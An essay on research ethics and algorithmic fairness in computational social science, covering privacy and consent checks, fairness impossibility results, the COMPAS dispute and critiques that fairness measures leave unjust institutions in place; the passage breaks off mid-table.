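# Limits of algorithmic fairness as a way of judging computational studies of society

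## Computational social science and the ethical checks it is expected to pass

Computational social science is the study of social life through large digital datasets, online experiments, network analysis, machine learning and simulation. It took shape in the 2000s, as phones, websites and payment systems began to record what millions of people did, and its researchers come from sociology, computer science, physics and economics. Lazer, Pentland and colleagues (2020), in *Computational Social Science*, count thousands of papers in the preceding decade and define the field broadly, as computational methods applied to "complex, typically large-scale, human (sometimes simulated) behavioral data". The sociologists Keuschnigg, Lovsjö and Hedström (2017), in *Analytical sociology and computational social science*, think it could do for sociology what econometrics, the statistical study of economic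 data, did for economics over half a century.

Much of computational social science involves finding patterns in records that people leave behind with no thought of research. *Measuring Large-Scale Social Networks with High Resolution* lists phone calls, GPS traces, card transactions, page visits and emails among the sources. A team with a phone company's call records can map how people move around a city and who talks to whom, which earlier researchers had to learn by asking people or watching them. Often the team then uses the records to train a machine-learning model, which fits a rule to past cases and applies it to new ones to predict, for example, who will move house, vote or be arrested.

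Simulation starts from rules instead of records. The researcher invents a population of artificial people, called agents, and lets them interact. *Advances in the agent-based modeling of economic and social behavior* describes each agent as having perceptions and some capacity to make decisions. Conte and Paolucci (2014), in *On agent-based modeling and computational social science*, describe the aim as explaining phenomena "by growing them". The textbook example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of housing, in which each household moves only when too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. The map tends to split into separate districts even when no household wants segregation and every household would accept being in a local minority.

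Online experiments change something on a website or app for some users and compare them with the rest. In the most notorious one, researchers from Facebook and two universities altered the News Feeds of almost 700,000 users without their knowledge to test whether moods spread. *Don't "research fast and break things"* (Leslie, 2022) treats the case as a warning about the new scale of research on human subjects.

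### Where the checks come from

The standard ethical checks for computational social science are whether a study protects people's privacy, whether they agreed to take part, and whether the data or the model is biased.

The field's textbooks were slow to cover research ethics. Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute in London, went through the early reference works and found that none of the 66 chapters in Nigel Gilbert's four-volume *Computational Social Science* (2010) is about ethics. A widely cited manifesto for the field, which Rosaria Conte and others published in 2012, does not mention research ethics. Claudio Cioffi-Revilla's introductory textbook of 2014 mentions ethics only twice in its ten chapters, both times in passing, and in a 2018 collection on big data the word "ethics" occurs twice, both times in the last chapter. These word counts cover only a handful of books,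 so they are better evidence of what the field taught newcomers than of how researchers behaved. Leslie also notes that an association of internet researchers had been issuing ethical guidelines since 2002. Still, as late as 2020, a review by Lazer and colleagues, most of them leading figures in the field, called the field's institutions for research ethics "still nascent".

Privacy and consent came to the field from medicine. ODISSEI's *Ethical Dimensions of Computational Social Science Research*, a primer from the Dutch data infrastructure for the social sciences, traces the line. After the Nazi medical experiments, the Nuremberg Code made voluntary consent the foundation of research on human beings. The Declaration of Helsinki (1964) added that benefits to society must never override the rights and welfare of the individual participant. The Belmont Report (1979) followed the exposure of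 the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, and it set out the three principles that American research ethics still uses:

- **Respect for persons.** People can decide for themselves, so the researcher must tell them what the study involves and obtain their free agreement.
- **Beneficence.** The researcher must keep harm as small, and benefit as large, as the study allows.
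- **Justice.** The burdens and rewards of research must fall fairly. Researchers may not load the risks onto people who are merely poor, captive or easy to recruit.

Universities apply these principles through ethics review, in which a committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) assesses a study before it starts. The law also protects privacy. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, gives special protection to data on ethnic origin, political opinions, health and sex life.

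The medical model fits some kinds of study better than others. Leslie separates participation-based research, where people knowingly answer a survey or join an experiment, from observation-based research, where the researcher records what people already do online. Survey researchers can ask for consent, although a page of text and a button is a poor substitute for a conversation. For found data, such as old taxi logs or scraped profiles, ODISSEI considers traditional consent impractical and sometimes impossible, since the people concerned seldom know that a study exists. Protecting them then depends mostly on protecting their privacy. Schelling's study requires neither consent nor privacy protection because its households are artificial.

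Bias checks come largely from statistics, particularly from educational and psychological testing, where researchers have long asked whether the same test score predicts the same performance in different groups. They now belong to algorithmic fairness, the field that defines, measures and corrects differences in how algorithms treat people or groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, many writers in the field understand fairness as a comparison between how an algorithm treats one person or group and how it treats another. Others hold that an algorithm can wrong a person regardless of how it treats anyone else, for instance by being inaccurate or impossible to understand. Bias checks are based on the comparative view.

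### Three different tests under one name

Researchers use "bias check" for at least three tests, and a study can pass any one of them and fail the others.

One check is whether the sample is representative. ODISSEI points out that social media data tend to contain too many young, urban, well-connected people and too few who are old, rural or poor. A researcher who uses such posts to measure the mood of a country therefore measures the mood of only part of it. Researchers usually test for this problem by comparing the make-up of the dataset with a census or a good survey, and correct it by collecting more data or giving the under-represented people more weight.

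Another check is whether measurement error differs between groups. A dataset can include everyone and still measure some of them less accurately. Koenecke (2023), in *Expert Insights into Fairness Issues in Computational Social Science Research*, describes auditing speech-to-text systems for racial disparities. If a sociologist transcribes interviews with a system that makes more mistakes on one group's speech, those errors will affect every later count of words or topics, however carefully the sociologist chose the interviewees. The same problem arises when a study uses a proxy for what it is trying to measure, such as arrests in police records as a proxy for crime. If officers patrol one district more heavily than another, the same conduct will lead to more recorded arrests there.

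The remaining test is whether a finished model's outcomes or errors differ between groups. Fairness researchers most often use the term in this sense, which is also the most mathematical. A model can give unequal results by one reasonable measure because it gives equal results by another.

### Two groups of a thousand

Suppose a tool sorts people into those it flags as likely to have some outcome, such as rearrest or dropping out of school, and those it does not. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives the most useful definitions here. The *base rate* is the share of a group who have the outcome. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who have it. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flagged. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flagged, and the *false negative rate*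 is the share it missed.

Many tools give a score instead of a yes or no. The standard requirement for scores is *calibration*, which means that people with the same score should have the outcome equally often, whichever group they belong to. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) uses a slightly stricter version, in which the score must also be a true probability. In each group, for example, about 70% of the people given a 70% risk should have the outcome.

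Two hypothetical groups have 1,000 people each, of whom 500 in group A and 200 in group B have the outcome. The tool's positive predictive value and sensitivity are both 80% in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, and have it | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged, but do not have it | 100 | 40 |
| Not flagged, but have it | 100 | 40 |
| Not flagged, and do not have it | 400 | 760 |
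| Positive predictive value | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |
| Sensitivity | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, and the tool finds the same share of the people it is looking for. Yet someone in group A who will never have the outcome runs four times the risk of a wrong flag that a similar person runs in group B. Nobody has tampered with the tool. The gap follows from an identity that Chouldechova states:

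$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

Here $p$ is the base rate, PPV is the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. A group of $N$ people has $pN(1-\text{FNR})$ correct flags, and for every correct flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the $(1-p)N$ people without the outcome gives the formula for the FPR. The FPR is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. When $p$ differs between the groups and PPV is the same, the two error rates cannot both be equal across the groups.

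A designer can shift the inequality from one measure to another but cannot remove it. If the designer sets a 5% false positive rate for group A as well and keeps the positive predictive value at 80%, sensitivity in group A falls to 20%, and the tool misses 400 of the 500 people in that group who have the outcome. If the designer instead lets group B's false positive rate rise to 20%, with sensitivity unchanged, only half of the people flagged in group B have the outcome, compared with 80% in group A.

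Kleinberg and colleagues prove a companion result for scores, and the core of it is short. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome. Let $x$ be the average score of people with the outcome and $y$ the average score of people without it, and require both averages to be the same in the two groups. Then in each group $px + (1-p)y = p$, which rearranges to

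$$y = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-x).$$

If the groups have different base rates, the same values of $x$ and $y$ can satisfy this for both groups only if $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, which is perfect prediction. So calibration and balanced errors can both hold only when prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that coming close to meeting all the conditions requires coming close to one of those two cases, and that the result applies to a panel of human judges as much as to an algorithm.

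Calibration does not guarantee that groups will have equal positive predictive values when everyone above a threshold is classed as high-risk. Chouldechova notes that whether they are equal depends on how scores are distributed within each group. If the flagged members of one group score just above the threshold and those of the other score far above it, the high-risk label will be correct more often for the second group, even when the score is perfectly calibrated.

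### The COMPAS dispute

These results came out of a dispute over COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for scoring criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. American courts use it in decisions on bail, sentencing and parole. It draws on 137 questions, none of them about race. In May 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* analyzed two years of follow-up records for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk.

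Northpointe rejected the charge of bias. About 60% of the people its tool rated as higher risk were arrested again, whether they were Black or white, and the company called the unequal errors a natural consequence of scoring groups with different distributions of risk. ProPublica replied that this was true but incomplete, and reported that the tool had wrongly flagged as higher risk 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend and 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who did not.

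Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, who were not defending the company, also criticized ProPublica's analysis in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (September 2016). They objected that ProPublica had combined medium-risk and high-risk defendants, and had tested the tool on people awaiting trial although its makers had designed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole. Applying the standards of educational and psychological testing, they found that rearrest rates rose with the risk category in much the same way for white and Black defendants. In the low category, 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants were rearrested; in the medium category, 53% and 56%; and in the high category, 73% and 75%.

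Both sides calculated correctly, but they divided by different totals. A judge looking at a flagged defendant wants to know how often flagged people reoffend, and on that measure the tool was nearly even. A defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know how often such people are flagged, and on that measure the tool was far from even. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica roughly the same thing, that what looks unbiased to the sentencer can be biased from the defendant's perspective.

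The identity explains part of the gap. Chouldechova reports that 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants in the Broward data reoffended within two years. That difference alone makes the factor $p/(1-p)$ about 1.6 times as large for Black defendants, whereas their false positive rate is 1.9 times as high. Most of the remainder comes from the tool's higher sensitivity for Black defendants (72% against 52%), which goes with flagging them more often. Some inequality is therefore unavoidable, but the identity does not determine its size.

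Whether unequal false positive rates harm anyone depends on what a court does with the score. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which flagged defendants get a longer penalty and the others a shorter one. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in penalty between the groups is the gap between the two penalties multiplied by the gap between the false positive rates. If a flag adds a year, then by ProPublica's figures Black defendants who would not reoffend get penalties about two and a half months longer, on average, than white defendants who would not reoffend. If a flag leads to drug treatment or help with housing, the same difference in rates is an advantage for Black defendants. Chouldechova concludes that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

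COMPAS is a commercial product, and most studies in computational social science are not used to make decisions about individuals. The dispute over COMPAS is still relevant to the field because it launched much of the literature that the field's bias checks now draw on. Researchers also build and test their own predictive models, and have to choose a measure of fairness for them. Koenecke, who uses the field's methods to audit online services, says that the competing definitions of fairness are all valid and that experts often disagree about which to use.

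### What lies behind the base rates

Flores and colleagues write in their rejoinder that racial differences in rearrest "describe the behavior of defendants and the criminal justice system, not assessment bias." This is right as a statement about testing, but it also shows the limit of a bias check. Fairness measures take the 51% and 39% rearrest rates as given and cannot explain what produced them. Flores and colleagues allow that the justice system may be biased against poor minorities, through policing, prosecution, judging or economic circumstances. They think a good risk tool could reduce that bias, and that rejecting such tools would send courts back to something worse.

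Critics of the standard checks start from the same two numbers and ask what produced them. They need a few terms to do it.

A *structural constraint* is a limit on what people can do that comes from institutions, laws, markets or history rather than from a single decision or decision-maker. For example, a defendant may stay in jail before trial because the law requires cash bail, local wages are low, and no relative has savings, even if the judge who set the bail treated everyone alike.

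*Structural injustice* is unjust disadvantage that many institutions produce together through their normal operation, often with no individual wrongdoer. Suppose people kept in jail lose their jobs, fall behind on rent, and move to a heavily policed area, where they encounter the police again. Each official involved may have followed the rules, but the next dataset will still show a higher rate of rearrest.

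*Power relations* are lasting differences in who can set the rules, control resources and decide what counts as knowledge. In Broward County, the legislature decides what is a crime, the police decide where to look for it, and a company decides which 137 questions measure risk, while the defendants decide none of this. Researchers are part of such relations too. Leslie points out that they depend on the companies and public bodies that hold the data, the computing power and much of the money.

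*Critical theory* is the tradition of social thought that has emphasized these matters most. It began with the Frankfurt School, a circle of philosophers and social scientists in Germany between the world wars. Critical theorists study how knowledge and institutions sustain domination, and they aim to change them as well as describe them. A critical theorist who reads a study that predicts rearrest will ask who wanted the prediction and what it newly allows them to do.

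The standard checks cover some of this. Belmont's principle of justice concerns how burdens are distributed, though ODISSEI observes that it traditionally applied to the selection of participants and the burdens and benefits of the research itself. A recidivism study also affects people who were never in it, whose parole may one day depend on its model. Abeba Birhane, a researcher on AI accountability, writes in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (2026) that the word "bias" leaves out power asymmetries and structural injustice, and makes harms look like accidental side effects.

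In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025), a Princeton computer scientist and co-author of a standard textbook on fairness in machine learning, asks whether the use of COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Someone might still object to jailing people for what they may do later, or to scores that a defendant can neither understand nor challenge. Narayanan takes no side on detention there, but argues that these objections would remain even if the bias check found no disparity.

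A research team might want to predict which defendants will miss a court hearing. Suppose it uses anonymised records, its ethics committee has approved the plan, every defendant has signed a consent form, the sample is representative of the county, and the error rates are equal across racial groups. The team finds that people who change address often are the most likely to miss hearings, and it recommends supervising them more closely. The study passes every check, but the team never looked at whether notices went to old addresses or whether the court sits only in working hours. Its recommendation may therefore target defendants for absences that the court's own procedures helped cause.

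## The case for privacy, consent and bias checks

The defendants in that study would still have been worse off without the checks. Their address histories might have leaked with names attached, the team might have enrolled them without telling them, and a model that made more mistakes about one racial group would have sent officers after more of the wrong people in that group. Researchers who rely on the checks defend them on modest grounds like these. A team can name each harm and look for it before collecting any data, and an outsider can repeat the search afterwards without sharing the team's politics or theory of society.

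### Salganik's principles

The sociologist Matthew Salganik makes the fullest version of this case in *Bit by Bit* (2017), a textbook on social research in the digital age. Salganik thinks most older research struck a reasonable ethical balance, and cites a review of laboratory experiments with more than 100,000 participants in all, whose author found one adverse event, a student upset about losing money in an economic game. This is weak evidence that ethics review works, because laboratory games are mild. Since then, researchers have gained power, which Salganik defines as "the ability to do things to people without their consent or even awareness", and rules and norms have not kept up.

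The test cases are three studies whose researchers did not ask for consent. The first is the Facebook experiment on moods. In the second, Tastes, Ties, and Time, researchers merged students' Facebook data with Harvard records. In the third, Encore, researchers measured internet censorship by making people's web browsers in 170 countries request pages that a government might be blocking.

Social scientists tend to treat ethics as a set of rules that a review board enforces, and data scientists tend to improvise. Salganik wants researchers to follow the existing rules and also to reason from four principles. Three come from the Belmont Report. The fourth, respect for law and public interest, comes from the Menlo Report, which a panel wrote for the US Department of Homeland Security after ethical failures in computer security research. Under this principle, researchers should try to obey the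 relevant laws, contracts and terms of service, and they should be open about their goals, methods and results. Salganik would sometimes allow researchers to break a website's terms if they publicly explain why, and he notes that Verizon and AT&T once had terms forbidding customers to criticise the companies.

By this reasoning, the team could have asked for consent before or after the Facebook experiment. Salganik adds that it could have tried to screen out users under 18, used more efficient statistics so that fewer people took part, and offered help to anyone who seemed to react badly. Salganik thinks the experiment did well on justice, because the burden fell on a random sample of the Facebook users most likely to benefit from the results.

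The principles can also conflict. Telling users afterwards what had happened would have respected them as persons, but it might have upset some of them, and Salganik offers no formula for weighing the two. Two careful researchers could start from the same principles and decide differently. Each should still explain the decision to the public, and much of Salganik's practical advice is meant to make researchers do so. He advises them to draft an ethical appendix before the study begins, and to ask whether they would be comfortable reading about their procedures on the front page of their home-town newspaper. American review boards must include at least one non-researcher, and Salganik, who has served on a board, found that these outsiders help to prevent groupthink.

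In the leading textbook defence of the checks, Salganik does not treat passing them as enough. He calls the board's approval "a floor, not a ceiling", and objects to labelling a study simply "ethical", because its researchers can then use the label as an excuse not to do better.

Clear standards can also make good research possible. During the Ebola outbreak of 2014, health officials wanted to know how people were moving around the worst-hit countries, and phone companies had call records that could have helped. Ethical and legal worries held up the analysis. Salganik thinks people give too little attention to the harm that ethical and legal uncertainty can do in this way.

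### Ethics as a problem for institutions

Salganik's advice is for individual, well-meaning researchers. Lazer and colleagues, including Salganik, argued in a 2020 *Science* article that the field's institutions were failing such researchers. They complained that the field had no "rules of the road" for handling digital data about people. Few universities gave researchers technical, legal or ethical help with sensitive data, and review boards dealt inconsistently with digital traces. Better consent forms could not solve the whole problem, because anyone who shares information about themselves also reveals something about the people they are connected to.

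They propose mostly organisational remedies. Professional associations would write ethical guidelines, and public funders and foundations would spend much more on ethics. They cite the Human Genome Project as a precedent, which devoted more than $300 million to its programme on ethical, legal and social implications. Secure data centres would have staff to grant access, monitor outputs and enforce privacy rules. Citizens could contribute their own data, as volunteers or for pay. Universities would reward work across departments, and the field would take on problems important enough to justify the expense.

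Some of this had already worked. Researchers were using secure centres to study government records, and a few telecoms and banking companies had tried similar arrangements. Most other companies were harder to bring in because they treat data as an asset, rather than holding them in trust as public agencies do. Lazer and colleagues called the existing patchwork of corporate favours "no longer acceptable as the mainstay" of the field. They wanted laws that would permit and require ethical access to data and rigorous audits of platforms, and they listed "balance of power" among the values that data policy should protect. But researchers cannot pass such laws themselves, and five years later two of the group were still objecting to how much power corporations have over data access (González-Bailón and Lazer, 2025, *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*).

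### A bias check in practice

Bias checks depend less on new institutions, since a small team can often run one from outside. To audit a speech-to-text system, for example, a team needs recordings of speakers from each group and an accurate human transcript of each recording. It then counts the words the system gets wrong. Koenecke and co-authors got the idea for their speech-to-text audit from Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's work on commercial facial analysis.

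Most of Koenecke's advice covers what to do before measuring starts. Researchers should share half-formed ideas with other people, because a colleague may warn them that scraping a certain website would be wrong. They should talk to the review board early, look closely at any dataset they plan to use, and publish a datasheet (a document on a dataset's origin and contents) with any they create. Koenecke thinks research has the most real-world effect when the team works with the communities concerned and earns their trust.

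Someone still has to choose among the competing definitions of fairness. Koenecke has partly addressed this by studying public opinion, in a project on how far people support balancing equity against efficiency in online advertising for welfare programmes. A bias check can be done without a complete theory of society, but someone must decide which groups to compare and which errors matter, and people with different politics may decide differently. Koenecke also passes on a colleague's wish for more work on how to "expand the pie", so that everyone can earn a living wage however it is split. Comparing error rates between groups could not show whether that had happened.

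### Technical work in the service of reform

In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2020) share this worry, accepting that a college which equalises its admission offers across groups may make it easier for everyone to put off improving high schools in poor neighbourhoods. They still think computing can help people who want structural reform, and describe four roles in which it could "support, rather than supplant" other approaches. This is the main argument that limited technical work can serve such reform.

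Computing is a *diagnostic* when researchers use it to measure a problem. Buolamwini and Gebru found that several commercial facial analysis systems did significantly worse on women and on people with darker skin. Microsoft and IBM then reported that they had made their systems more accurate. After further research and advocacy, some governments restricted or banned facial recognition. The same measurement therefore supported both giving police a better tool and taking it away.

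Abebe and colleagues also suggest treating formal definitions of fairness as diagnostics. On that view, a bias check is a measurement, and a good result does not prove that the system is just. Problems arise when people treat the measurement as a target. If an employer selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of another, US regulators treat this as strong evidence of discrimination. Some practitioners now enforce the 80% line strictly while overlooking other kinds of bias. A diagnosis may also change nothing. The rough numbers of Americans who are in prison or homeless are well known, but the will to act is missing.

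As a *formalizer*, computing forces people to say exactly what they want. Abebe and colleagues give an example close to the study of missed hearings. The legal question at a bail hearing is whether the defendant will flee or violently harm someone before trial, but some tools predict whether they will miss any appointment. Many people miss hearings because they have no transport or have confused the time or place. Once a designer has written down "will miss an appointment" as the target, a defence lawyer can object that it is the wrong one more easily than they could challenge a judge's private sense of "risk".

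Abebe and two other researchers showed elsewhere how much can depend on the choice of goal. Suppose an agency can subsidise one of two households that have lost income. Household A has a 90% chance of eviction, which the subsidy would cut to 80%. Household B has a 40% chance, which it would cut to 10%. If the agency wants as few evictions as possible, it should help B, because the expected number is then 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, against 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 if it helps A. If it wants to reduce the risk of the worst-off household, it should help A, whose risk would otherwise stay at 90%. Both goals are defensible, but an agency that has to program its decision must pick one. It might do so out of public view, and it might pick whichever goal suits the data it already has. Abebe and colleagues also warn that models of this kind encourage institutions to judge individuals when they should be judging policies.

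*Rebuttal* means using technical knowledge to show that a technical fix cannot work. The impossibility results on calibration and error rates are an example, since no better algorithm can overcome them. US immigration officials also planned to use an algorithm to assess whether visa applicants would become "positively contributing" members of society. A group of computing scholars wrote to say that no computational method could do this reliably, and the agency later dropped the plan, though not necessarily because of the letter.

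Rebutting the claim that a technology works can also backfire if the technology improves. Opponents of surveillance cameras used to argue that the cameras did not work, and the criminologist Kevin Haggerty asked whether they would be any happier with cameras that did. If the only complaint about police facial recognition is that it misidentifies Black people more often, a more accurate system would resolve it. Nabil Hassein argued early on that making the technology equally accurate for everyone was a different project from restricting police use of it.

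The fourth role is *synecdoche*, a part that stands for the whole. In *Automating Inequality*, Virginia Eubanks writes about an automated welfare system in Indiana, a scheme in Los Angeles that ranks homeless people for scarce housing, and a model in Pennsylvania that predicts child abuse. Eubanks's real subject is poverty, but Abebe and colleagues suspect that a book about poverty in general would have found fewer readers. Those readers may still conclude that the software was the problem. Sebastian Benthall, another critic, calls the AI ethics community's focus on engineers and technology companies a "moral smokescreen".

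Abebe and colleagues chose all these examples, and they do not count how often measurement has led to reform and how often it has taken the place of reform. Los Angeles is probably their best case. The city's 2016 homelessness strategy drew on the ranking scheme, and more money for housing and homelessness services followed. This shows that technical work can help. But people outside the research had to campaign for the restrictions on facial recognition, and a team that publishes its audit and moves on cannot count on anyone doing the same.

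### Scholarship and political action

Aksoy, Manzo and colleagues (2026) think researchers should not join such campaigns as part of their work. They take this position in *Standards in sociology*, a statement published in *Rationality and Society* for the 25th anniversary of the European Academy of Sociology, a fellowship of scholars that promotes rigorous research. The statement proposes that sociologists integrate theory with evidence, open their methods and data to inspection, and take care when they engage with social issues. It is not about privacy or consent, but it gives reasons for judging research by how people carried it out.

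Aksoy and colleagues accept that scholars have the same right as any citizen to act politically, and say that many of the academy's fellows came to sociology because they wanted to improve the world. But, following the sociologist Robert Merton, they separate producing knowledge from acting to change society, which they say is "not within our remit". One reason is that values can bias the design of a study, and so distort what it measures and how its authors interpret it. Another is credibility, because the academy wants to give European institutions independent advice, and officials have little use for advice they can guess from the adviser's politics. Aksoy and colleagues also complain that funding bodies increasingly put political criteria ahead of scientific quality. If sociologists judged one another's work by its politics, they would find it awkward to object when a ministry did the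 same.

They would therefore resist judging research by whose side it is on, and would ask whether others can inspect the evidence and the steps that led to the conclusion. By contrast, Petter Törnberg and Justus Uitermark hold that computational social science already serves companies and states, so its researchers cannot stay out of politics by avoiding activism.

Separating scholarship from activism protects the work done between asking a question and answering it. It has less to do with who chose the question or paid for the data. The statement also has a theoretical leaning. Aksoy and colleagues prefer explanations that trace social outcomes to people's beliefs, desires and actions, and to the networks and opportunities around them. A scholar who begins with institutions or history could fairly call that a theory of society. But they also accept descriptive and qualitative research,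 and studies that evaluate policies and propose new ones. They say their principles apply to the discipline as a whole and are not for grading individual sociologists.

The journal invited comments, and several appeared that summer. Zeng (2026), in *Extending the standards*, endorses all three principles, including the one on politics, and wants sociologists to apply them more widely, through reciprocal collaboration with researchers in the Global South. *Standards in sociology: Agreeing on principles, disagreeing on ambition* (2026) also broadly agrees with the principles and questions what practical consequences follow. *Embracing sociology as an open science* (2026) discusses the principle of openness. Przepiorka, in *Independent sociology in an asymmetric society*, warns that the platforms' control of data threatens independent research.

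A Polish exchange bears more directly on the dispute with critical theory. *On Contemporary Sociology*, a reply to Tomasz Zarycki, shares the critics' view that sociology's mission is to criticise power in the interest of society, but argues that without careful evidence and causal models the discipline would only become more dependent on political actors. If this is right, scholars can reject the academy's reluctance to engage in politics and still want its research standards.

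### Who is harmed, by whom and when

The checks work best when a researcher might harm a participant during a study or soon after it. In a lecture at the University of Oxford (2022), the philosopher Alex John London argued that orthodox research ethics is too narrow because it treats research as a private transaction between researcher and participant. Salganik also considers harm beyond the participants. He discusses an experiment in which researchers gave awards to a few deserving Wikipedia editors to see whether they would contribute more, and points out that a flood of awards could have disrupted the whole community without harming any single editor. Even so, the Facebook experiment did well on justice because its subjects resembled the people who might benefit, a comparison that leaves out what the company might do with the knowledge that it can shift its users' moods.

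The checks also assume that the person who might do harm is a researcher. The Belmont Report covers research, meaning the search for general knowledge, and excludes everyday practice. At the time of the mood experiment, Facebook routinely ran large experiments without outside review, while Cornell, where two of the researchers worked, required its board to review almost all experiments. Salganik's definition of power as the ability to act on people without their consent fits this division. A signed form removes that power, but it changes very little if power is the ability to set the rules. A defendant who signs one still cannot move the court's hours to the evening. Salganik acknowledges that the chapter on ethics leaves out the regulation of companies' data and mass surveillance by governments.

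Salganik uses a much darker example to raise the problem of timing. Officials in several European countries compiled censuses and population registers that later helped the Nazis and their allies find Jews and Roma. The statisticians who collected such data in peacetime almost certainly meant well, and reviewers of their plans would have noticed the danger only if they had asked what a different government might do with the files.

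Harm that is already under way is even harder for the checks to catch. The court in the missed-hearings study was sending notices to old addresses before the researchers arrived, and it would keep doing so after they left. When a review board weighs risks against benefits, it compares the world with the study to the world without it. The misaddressed notices are the same in both, so the board doesn't count their harm unless the study makes it worse.

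Defenders can reply that research ethics is narrow to protect individuals. By London's account, people feared that if society had a duty to carry out research, researchers would use that duty to override individual rights. London thinks the field gave up too much for this protection, but the fear was reasonable after Tuskegee. A wider remit would also be dangerous, because a board that could judge whether a study of bail advances justice would need a view on bail, and it could block a study for being too critical of the courts as easily as for being too favorable to them.

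## The argument that fairness measures leave unjust institutions in place

A review board has some reason to stay out of arguments about bail. Fairness researchers have less of an excuse, because they say they are measuring fairness, and a tool can score well while it helps to run an unjust bail system. Critics have built an argument on this. In steps, it goes like this:

1. A fairness measure compares how a system treats different people or groups.
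2. To make the comparison, the researcher takes other things as given: the purpose of the system, the categories it uses, and the inequalities that existed before anyone entered it.
3. Any of those things can be unjust.
4. So a system can satisfy the measure and still be unjust.
5. When people treat a good score as the end of the matter, the injustice stays in place and may become harder to challenge.

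One example is enough to show that a system can satisfy fairness measures and still be unjust. Weinberg (2022) retells one about the ride-hailing company Uber in *Rethinking Fairness*, a survey of 58 critiques. Uber could match drivers to riders so that drivers of every race and sex were equally likely to find passengers and earned similar wages. If the same algorithm also lowered everyone's pay, say from $20 an hour to $15, the groups would still be equal. It is harder to establish what happens after a system scores well on the measures, because that depends on how officials, companies and researchers behave.

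Not every fairness measure takes existing inequalities as given. One measure, *statistical parity*, requires a system to flag the same share of each group whatever their base rates. In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000, where 500 and 200 people had the outcome, a designer might flag 350 in each. Unlike calibration, this measure overrides the inequality in the data, but it still can't explain why the outcome is two and a half times as common in one group.

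### A boundary around the tool

Programmers learn early to treat a system as a box defined by its inputs and outputs, and to ignore everything else. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that this habit misleads people who work on fairness, and they describe five traps such people can fall into. In their view, fairness is a property of social systems such as courts and labour markets, so calling a risk score fair on its own is a category error.

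Designers fall into the *framing trap* when they leave out part of the system that determines the outcome. For example, a risk tool scores defendants, but a judge decides whether to release them. If a tool recommends release for 60 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups, judges might follow it for one group but detain a quarter of the people it would release in the other. Judges would then release 60 people from the first group and 45 from the second, even though the tool recommended release at equal rates. A study by Megan Stevenson, cited by Narayanan, found something similar in Kentucky. Risk assessment there helped white defendants more than Black defendants, because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient about bail than judges in racially mixed urban areas did. Within the same county, release increased by similar amounts for both groups.

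People fall into the *portability trap* when they move a tool to a setting it doesn't fit. A programmer can treat predicting rearrest, loan default and poor job performance as the same task, and one well-regarded paper describes a "fair wrapper" to put around any classifier. Even two courts may differ too much to use the same tool. Selbst and colleagues give the example of French generators and light bulbs that failed in West Africa because their designers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for the electricity.

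In the *formalism trap*, people mistake a formula for fairness itself. An employer who fires someone because of race breaks the law, but one who fires the same person for another reason may not, even though the outcome is the same. The American 80% guideline on hiring is also only the first step in a legal test. The employer then has to show that the selection method relates to the job, and the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative.

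The *ripple effect trap* is the failure to foresee how a tool will change the institution around it. Judges punish for at least seven recognised reasons, including rehabilitation and deterrence. A risk score estimates only how likely someone is to reoffend, so judges who see one every day may come to give more weight to locking people up.

Finally, a designer who starts from a tool never seriously considers not using one. This mistake is called the *solutionism trap*. In the study of missed hearings, the best solution might be an evening session and an up-to-date address list.

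A better model could help with some of these problems. Researchers can study how judges respond to scores, and Selbst and colleagues recommend drawing a model's boundary to include at least one technical and one social element. They raise the possibility that no tool should exist only when discussing the solutionism trap, and there they mostly advise caution when nobody knows enough about the setting. Their argument shows that a fair tool does not make a court fair, but a reader could accept it and still think the courts basically just. Showing that the courts are unjust requires a separate argument.

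### What fairness research inherited from the law

In *Where fairness fails*, Hoffmann (2019) finds the same weaknesses in fairness research that critical legal scholars had found in American antidiscrimination law. One weakness is the search for a culprit. Alan Freeman argued in 1978 that the Supreme Court had come to require victims of discrimination to identify a blameworthy person and trace a particular harm to that person's conduct. The law therefore did not cover conditions that no particular person had caused. Hoffmann argues that researchers who look for bad data or a bad algorithm have only replaced the human culprit with a technical one.

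Another inherited weakness is to look at one kind of disadvantage at a time. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw showed that Black women lost employment cases partly because courts compared them with Black men on race and with white women on sex. A bias check can make the same mistake, as in this invented case:

| | Applicants | Hired | Hiring rate |
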